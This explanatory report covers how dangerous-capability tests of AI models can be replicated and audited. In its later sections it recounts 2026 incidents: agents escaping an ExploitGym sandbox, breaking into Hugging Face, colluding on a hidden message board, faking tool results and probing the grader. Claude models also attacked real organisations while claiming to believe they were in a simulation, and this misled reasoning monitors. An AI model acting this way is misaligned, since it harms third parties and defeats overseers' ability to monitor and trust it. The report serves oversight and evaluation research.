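
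A repeat with 2026 models would test whether those models help novices, but it couldn't confirm or refute the 2025 result. Researchers also couldn't attribute every difference between the two results to the models, because people have had more practice with AI since then and the internet has changed for both groups. For example, participants could now find the trial's paper online, with its tasks and pass marks.

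The new internet group would indicate only roughly how much the conditions had changed. In the original group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which gives a 95% range of about 3% to 14% for the success rate, so a new group could score 12% even if nothing had changed. Small groups also limit the main comparison, between the internet and AI groups. The METR post gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If 7% of the internet group and 22% of the AI group succeeded, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 12%, it would need more than 500 people in each group.

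The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. It argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. Adding a model is easy if every participant may use any model, as in 2025. To measure each model separately, or to compare an old model with a new one, the researchers would need an additional group of participants for each model.

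One part of the trial, predicting its results, can't be repeated by anyone who already knows them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, they expected 27% of people to complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. Those predictions show how surprising the result was.

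### Reference models and old transcripts

Testers who rebuild an old test need to know whether it is still as hard as it was. An open-weight reference model can help, because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. The developer tests this model alongside its own and stores both scores. Years later, an outside team starts by running the reference model in the rebuilt test.

Suppose the reference model scored 30% in the invented test in 2026 and scores 38% in the rebuilt version in 2030. With ten attempts at each of the same 50 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points. The model's weights are the same, so something else in the test setup has probably changed. The team can look for the cause, perhaps a repaired server or a more lenient grader, before it spends money on a model that is harder to obtain.

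The team shouldn't simply subtract 8 points from every other model's score. The change may have made easy tasks easier without affecting the hard ones, which would help a weak model more than a strong one. A reference model also has to succeed fairly often to be useful. If it scores zero in both years, the team can't tell whether the test became harder. Two or three reference models of different strengths would be better than one. They add to the cost of the original test, but open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than the frontier model the test was meant for.

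If the original model is gone for good, the team can still have its transcripts regraded. To limit the work, experts can regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades. If they regraded 100 of the 500 attempts and disagreed with the original grader on 4, the 95% range for the true rate of disagreement would be roughly 2% to 10%. If the original score was 42% and the threshold was 50%, that range might be too wide, and the experts would have to regrade more attempts.

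Transcripts from a human trial take longer to assess. The METR post raises the problem of how researchers can search hundreds of pages of conversation for the places where a model gave bad advice. Gaps in the archive can make the assessment harder. Hong and colleagues could count the images that participants uploaded to OpenAI's and Google's models, but not to Claude, because they had no way to export files from the Claude data.

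A team could also put the novices' old questions to a newer model and ask experts to compare its answers with the old ones. This would cost far less than a new trial and could show whether the advice has improved. But it only works well for the first question in each conversation, because the novice asked later questions after reading the old model's answers and might have asked quite different ones after reading better answers.

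## Who may see the records?

A record detailed enough for a stranger to repeat a weapons-capability test may also help somebody make a weapon. It may show competitors how the developer works, and a leak of the test's tasks would spoil the test for later models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. These are good reasons to keep the record from the public, but a team that wants to repeat the test still needs most of it.

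### What a developer can withhold

In a biological test, the most hazardous parts of the file are usually the answer key and the transcripts of successful attempts. A team repeating the test can use the key without reading it if a program sends the questions to the model, passes its answers to the grader, and shows the team only the marks. Nobody on the team would then notice a mistake in the key, so at least one qualified outsider should read everything. The public can judge roughly what the test measured from the type of threat, the number and format of the tasks, the limits, and the score with its error.

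Some trade secrets are easy to leave out. Anthropic mentions information about computing power and training, and a team can run a checkpoint without knowing how the developer trained it. If the team suspects that the training data contained the tasks, the developer can search the data while the team watches. The harness is harder to withhold because it can change a score by tens of points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but the team can run it on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Other cases will be harder. A person who knows about evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

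To prevent leaks, the developer can share the tasks only with the few people who rerun the test. Outside evaluators need to protect their own private tasks from the developer. When they send those tasks to a model through the developer's API, they give the text to the company whose next model they may want to test. They need either a promise that the company won't train on the text or a copy of the model on a machine whose data the company can't read.

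Records of human trials also contain personal data. A team repeating a trial will recruit new participants, so it doesn't need the old participants' names. To reanalyse the old results, it needs each person's group, background and outcome, filed under a code. Codes don't always hide people's identities, however. Only 9 of the 153 participants in the 2025 novice trial completed all three core tasks, and a colleague might recognise one of them from a few details. Participants may also have typed personal information into their conversations with the model. Somebody has to remove this information before sharing the transcripts, but its removal should rarely affect a judgement of the model's biology advice.

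A government tester may base its tasks on classified intelligence, such as where a foreign weapons programme got stuck. It can withhold the source of the intelligence without affecting replication, but if the tasks are secret, only another team with security clearance can run them. This may become more common in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency and several departments to take a more active role in AI risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

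### Who has a right to look

American law deals almost entirely with the right to read the file, which is separate from the right to run the test. The table includes auditors under AB 1405, a California law from September 2026.

| Reader | Working files of a test | Running the test |
|---|---|---|
| The public | No right | No right |
| Evaluator hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows |
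| Auditor under Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Not mentioned |
| Auditor registered under California's AB 1405, from 2029 | No right of access | No right |
| State attorneys general | No explicit right in the AI laws | No explicit right |
| European Commission | On request | Can evaluate the model itself |
| UK's AISI | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |

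The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Auditors have to judge whether the developer follows its own framework, which covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities, so they have a strong argument for seeing test records. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and restrict their notes and copies.

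State officials in Illinois receive less information than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted report, and they have no explicit right to the unredacted one, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally, presumably through an investigation.

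From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they conduct a covered audit, according to the enacted text published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI model to comply with state law. The auditor's report must include "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis" of its results and describe material gaps in the auditor's access. If a developer refused to show its harness to an auditor who needed it, the auditor would have to report the refusal.

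The auditor must keep this documentation for at least ten years, so there would be a second copy that the developer couldn't delete. But that copy might contain few test records, because an audit of internal controls can rely on memos and sign-offs. The report goes to the audited company, not to the state. The state agency that runs the register can obtain information while investigating an auditor's misconduct, but it has no general right to inspect reports.

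No California law yet requires a frontier developer to have such an audit. A companion law deals with "independent verification organisations", which the state will designate as expert in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says the state has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them. Hiring one will be voluntary. In August, BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments that made this clear.

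The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year and show it all the materials reasonably necessary for the review. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements were consistent with the verifier's findings. The attorney general and the state's new AI office could inspect the unredacted report on request, which Illinois doesn't provide for. Senator Gounardes introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, and the printed text lists no step after its referral to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology.

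The European Commission has the strongest powers, backed by fines. AISI has the practical skill but depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily. It was able to compare two checkpoints of Mythos Preview because it received both, but a developer that disliked the results could decline to send another checkpoint.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September. These evaluators could see tests while they are under way, including runs that the company never reports in a system card.

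Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, supports the idea. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the company uses a model internally. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo wrote the principles with the risk of models subverting their developers in mind, but they would also suit a claim such as "the model scores below 50% on our network test". Apollo has a stake in this, because it has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

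On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other voluntary steps, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could arguably keep this promise by hiring someone to review its paperwork, without letting anyone rerun a test.

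Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. In its October update, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the full version.

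Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so any such rule can apply only to individual staff.

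CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. This matters for test records because an outsider may only learn about a missing run from somebody who was there.

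### Sharing a file without publishing it

Under tiered access, a developer decides which readers may see each part of the file. It could publish a description of the test, give vetted researchers the harness with a few harmless tasks, and show the whole file to one or two evaluators. The public report should list what the developer withheld and who has seen it. An evaluator who has read the whole file can then state publicly whether the withheld material supports the developer's conclusion, as STREAM (McCaslin et al.) proposes. Developers already use a simple form of tiered access when they show evaluators material they withhold from the public.

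For the most sensitive tier, the developer can set up a secure room. Evaluators leave their phones outside and read the file on a computer with no outside connection, and a staff member checks their notes for secrets before they leave. Lawyers in American patent cases often inspect source code in much the same way. From 2028, Illinois will let developers require that reviews take place on their premises. A complete ban on notes would make such reviews much less useful, because an auditor would have to memorize thirty settings to compare them with next year's file. A better rule would allow notes on settings and scores but forbid copying the tasks.

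Reading the file doesn't replicate the test. To do that, evaluators can run the developer's code on its premises:

1. They compute the hashes of the checkpoint, harness and tasks, and compare them with the record.
2. They run a known solution to confirm that the simulated network works.
3. They choose tasks at random, so that the developer can't prepare for them, and run the attempts themselves.
4. They take away the scores and leave the tasks and transcripts behind.

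A partial rerun can be informative. If the evaluators chose 20 of the 50 tasks in the invented test and made ten attempts at each, 95% of the time their score would fall within about 8 points of the developer's score on the same tasks. (This assumes the same checkpoint and the earlier mix of tasks with 20% and 80% success rates.) Employee-like access could include this kind of rerun. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview used the institute's own tasks, so they didn't check Anthropic's scores.

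A developer can also commit to a record without showing it to anybody. When it finishes a test, it puts the tasks, harness, settings, transcripts and results into one archive and prints the archive's hash in the system card. If an auditor later opens the archive and computes the same hash, nobody has changed the contents since publication. The archive should include a long random string. Without one, if a developer hashed only the number of successes in 500 attempts, anyone could hash all 501 possible numbers and find the one that matched.

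A hash doesn't show that the archive was accurate or complete when the developer sealed it. A developer could run a test five times and seal only the records of the run it liked best. Requiring the developer to publish a hash of the plan before each run would make the other four harder to hide. The method also fails if the developer deletes the archive, so an outside custodian should hold an encrypted copy. None of the laws described here requires sealed records, which are still a proposal for dangerous-capability tests.

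If outsiders can't use the original tasks, the developer can give them substitutes of matched difficulty. It could write 100 tasks, try several models on them, and pair tasks with similar success rates. A coin toss then decides which task in each pair stays secret and which goes to outsiders. With perfectly matched pairs and ten attempts per task, a checkpoint's scores on the two sets would differ about as much as its scores on two runs of the same tasks, which are usually within 5 points of each other, as calculated earlier. With a random split and no pairing, the gap could reach about 13 points.

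Pairs of tasks that are equally hard for today's models may not be equally hard for later ones, especially once the outsiders' tasks leak. Substitutes also can't reveal a fault in the secret tasks. Biology researchers use harmless substitutes, as the novice trial did with a virus that doesn't cause disease, but these aren't necessarily as difficult as the dangerous version. Carefully matched sets appear to be only a proposal.

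### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

The developer chooses and pays the evaluator in most of these arrangements. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Anthropic similarly thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These rules remove the most direct conflicts, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again.

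One argument for accepting such evaluators is that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. AB 1405 likewise doesn't treat reasonable payment for an audit as a prohibited interest in itself. There may also be few alternatives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, argues that the state has limited resources and expertise to do audits itself. A replication also leaves less room for flattery than a general opinion, because another team can check its score.

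Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* (2026), argues the opposite. She says a developer that pays an assessor and decides whether to rehire it has significant leverage over its findings, and cites Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while also working as its consultant. She wants an independent body to accredit assessors, and confidentiality agreements that can't keep findings from regulators. She would also require "capability replication", in which assessors check that a developer's own results are accurate and not cherry-picked, which a compliance audit alone wouldn't establish.

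The comparison with financial auditing is weaker than it looks, because financial auditors have detailed common standards and professional bodies that can discipline them. In a passage quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, BSA objected to the 2025 bill, arguing that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. BSA was arguing against mandatory audits, but its objection is also a reason to be cautious about relying on voluntary ones. The final version of AB 1405 addresses part of the problem by setting rules of conduct, but one rule is weaker than in the 2025 version, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

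Control over publication probably matters more than payment. A developer that can block reports could hire several honest evaluators and let only the one with the most favourable result publish, just as it could choose among its own runs. In the earlier example, where the true success rate was 52%, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of three evaluators scores below the 50% threshold, even if all three do their work properly.

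The companies' stated terms differ on what evaluators may publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek approval over the full text but does redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters has also seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

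A paid team can reasonably count as an independent replicator if it agrees its fee in advance, chooses which tests to rerun, runs them itself, and can publish the score whatever it is. An experienced evaluator on the terms Anthropic describes could meet this standard, but a new one that needs the company's approval couldn't. An evaluator on OpenAI's terms could also meet it if the company can't redact a score as confidential. Accreditation, which New York's bill would require from 2029, would help by letting the state decide who is qualified, but the developer would still choose among the accredited firms. To remove the developer's leverage, a regulator would have to assign the evaluator itself and collect the fee from the developer.

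## What have outside checks and stored records shown?

No outside team, including any government institute, appears to have published a full replication of a developer's dangerous-capability result using the developer's own tasks, harness and checkpoint. This may change, since the companies promised to embed evaluators only recently, in September 2026. Some partial checks have been done. The evidence about the value of stored transcripts is better, because two developers had to search theirs in 2026 to find out what their models had done.

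### Parallel tests

SecureBio's run of its own virology test on o3 is probably the closest thing to a replication, but SecureBio used a different answer format and slightly different questions than OpenAI did. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't confirm Anthropic's scores either, because AISI wrote its own tasks.

A later model, Claude Mythos 5, provides a better comparison, although the tests concern what it is inclined to do, not what it can do. In August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber test. Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own records. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training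 or because they realise they are being evaluated.

Anthropic built a simulation that recreates parts of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI also ranked Mythos 5 as the most aggressive, so the ranking is probably not specific to Anthropic's simulation. The cause of the difference is much less certain, because a model could get the same score by learning restraint or by learning to spot tests. Anthropic credits changes in training for a decline in one of the underlying faults. But it also reports that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is cautious about what they would do in a real environment.

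Government institutes have also tested models together through the NAAIMES network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants and explains that they wanted to align how they test agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity part.

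Competent teams can use exercises like these to find where they set up the same test differently, before a dispute about a particular score begins. However, the exercises don't check developers' published scores. Matching results from all the institutes would be evidence that they could apply a common method consistently, but a developer using another method could still have the wrong answer.

Outsiders can also check a developer's argument without running any tests. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic shared some unpublished material for the review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, since a weak argument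 can have a true conclusion.

### Tests that repeat their own mistakes

A replication can match the original score exactly and still be wrong if the test marks correct work as a failure. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model changes the project's code, and automated checks decide whether the change works. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, although SWE-bench Verified isn't itself a dangerous-capability test.

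OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the checks insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need.
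- In 26, they tested for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The checks for one problem require a function with a specific name that the problem's description never gives, so a correct function with another name fails. The same code will fail again if a second team runs it through the same checks, however good the records are.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the faults may have been hiding further progress.

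However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would be worth 6.2 percentage points on the full set. In one of these, its written reasoning showed that it remembered release notes describing the required change. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, so they had evidently seen these during training. The benchmark was therefore crediting memorised work as well as rejecting some correct solutions.

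The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. This was a sensible way to find checks that were too strict, but it would usually miss checks that were too lenient, because a model will usually pass if the checks accept broken code.

OpenAI had created the 500-problem set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, but this had not prevented the faults. After the audit, it recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found widespread faults there too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. The research organisation Epoch AI found similar faults in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult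 maths problems, and in June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of them.

Checks that are too strict are particularly harmful in a dangerous-capability test because they make a model look safer than it is. The European code requires internal validity as well as reproducibility, so a developer can't satisfy it with a result that is reproducible but wrong.

ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability test that OpenAI ran in July 2026, had this kind of fault. It measures whether a model can exploit a specified security flaw in a piece of software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. If the true figure is 35%, a model that honestly solves every possible task will score only 65%. A model would then have to solve 77% of the possible tasks to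 reach a threshold of 50%.

OpenAI's version of the test could also have produced a score that was far too high. The agents had worked out how to generate the right flags without exploiting the targets, and OpenAI had no check for this. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting those flags, but didn't because they wrongly expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them.

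A record that included a working solution to each task would have exposed the impossible ones. Anthropic now asks outside partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it, partly because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for solutions outside the permitted area (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face investigation

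During the ExploitGym tests in July 2026, agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was running them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models to analyse the data.

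Wijk and colleagues had two main sources. One was a copy of an improvised message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators estimated from these sources that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's grader worked.

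For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, using a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report because of the larger set. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

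To test whether the new set was complete, they randomly chose 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a developer has handed over everything, if there is a second record to compare with the first.

The investigators still had to work around several gaps:

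- Many transcripts had lost small pieces, partly because the agents' working environments had reset, and some appeared to end early.
- Agents had exchanged some messages on other services, which the copy of the board didn't include.
- Each transcript had only approximate times for its start and end, so the investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action. They checked their method against 20 exact times.
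- They couldn't question the research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

At least 96 of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash of the stored archive wouldn't reveal the faked results, because they were already in the transcripts when the developer saved them. A separate log of what the computer did, kept where the agent couldn't reach it, would let investigators check the transcript.

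The message board raises similar doubts. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. Frequent automatic copies, stored elsewhere, would have made this easier to check.

An earlier board may have been lost. OpenAI told the investigators that it switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased all the messages on the old one. But OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July. Both statements could be true if OpenAI saved a copy before erasing the live board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

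### Evidence that nobody understood in time

OpenAI had evidence of unusual behaviour weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board around 26 May, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server that the agents used for messages. OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days later, before its incident-response leaders understood the significance of the message board.

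OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The companies needed records from both sides to establish that they were investigating the same event.

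Even people who had the records had trouble analysing them with AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face asked two Anthropic models to analyse its logs, and both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The METR and Redwood team also had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. A company that stores transcripts of cyber tests therefore also needs a tool that can analyse them without refusing.

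The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The model made serious mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart and reporting differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected them.

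OpenAI controlled the scope of the investigation and could redact any unpublished information from the report. It limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again. They stand by their conclusions, which cover how the agents behaved but not how well OpenAI responded.

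### Searching 481 million transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The company managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

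These organisations might never have learned what had happened if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts. But keeping them had not been enough, because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and it doesn't give the sample's size. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample only about a 47% chance. Random samples are useful for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but finding a few serious incidents requires searching all the transcripts.

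The first search missed a fourth incident. In August, before METR's outside investigation had begun, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it found a batch of runs with internet access that it had overlooked. One of them, from January, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents dated from April, so this finding changed the public record.

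Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
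| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |

OpenAI had the shortest delay, probably in part because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the January transcript would have been gone before anyone looked for it. None of the American state laws described earlier would have prevented the deletion. In September 2026, Google also confirmed an event from a test in May, but that date doesn't establish when the company first knew.

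The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about one, and that finding out is expensive. Computing for the Hugging Face investigation cost $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, analysing Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion, so Anthropic must have read most of them far less closely, or they must have been much shorter. Either way, analysing transcripts can cost far more than storing them. A legislature that wants companies to find such incidents would have to require them to search their records as well as keep them.

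METR also runs its own tests. METR (2026) reports that, as of 31 August, an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. After Anthropic's experience, it would be sensible to treat any initial scan as provisional.

### Running a model again from the middle of a transcript

Anthropic's first interpretation of its transcripts was too favourable. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real, but it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

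By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It had used resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in a stored transcript and let it continue. They can also change the evidence the model sees to test whether its behaviour changes.

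When the researchers restarted the internal research model, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped in July's transcript only by luck. Researchers can learn from one transcript what a model did once, but not how often it would do the same again. Judging a model from a single attempt at a test has the same problem, although in this case the attempt had affected a real company.

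When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to a different change, carrying on much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic tested new monitoring programs that check a model's stored reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. These programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. Investigators therefore need a record of what the environment returned, so that they can judge whether the model's account was reasonable.

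Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can build on its analysis. Anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the transcript, but repeating the resampling would require access to the same model. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing that kind of access with METR, as well as access to all the transcripts. The agreement they later signed covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

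The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack couldn't do these experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI reports moving that model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, so it could still let someone run them under tight security.
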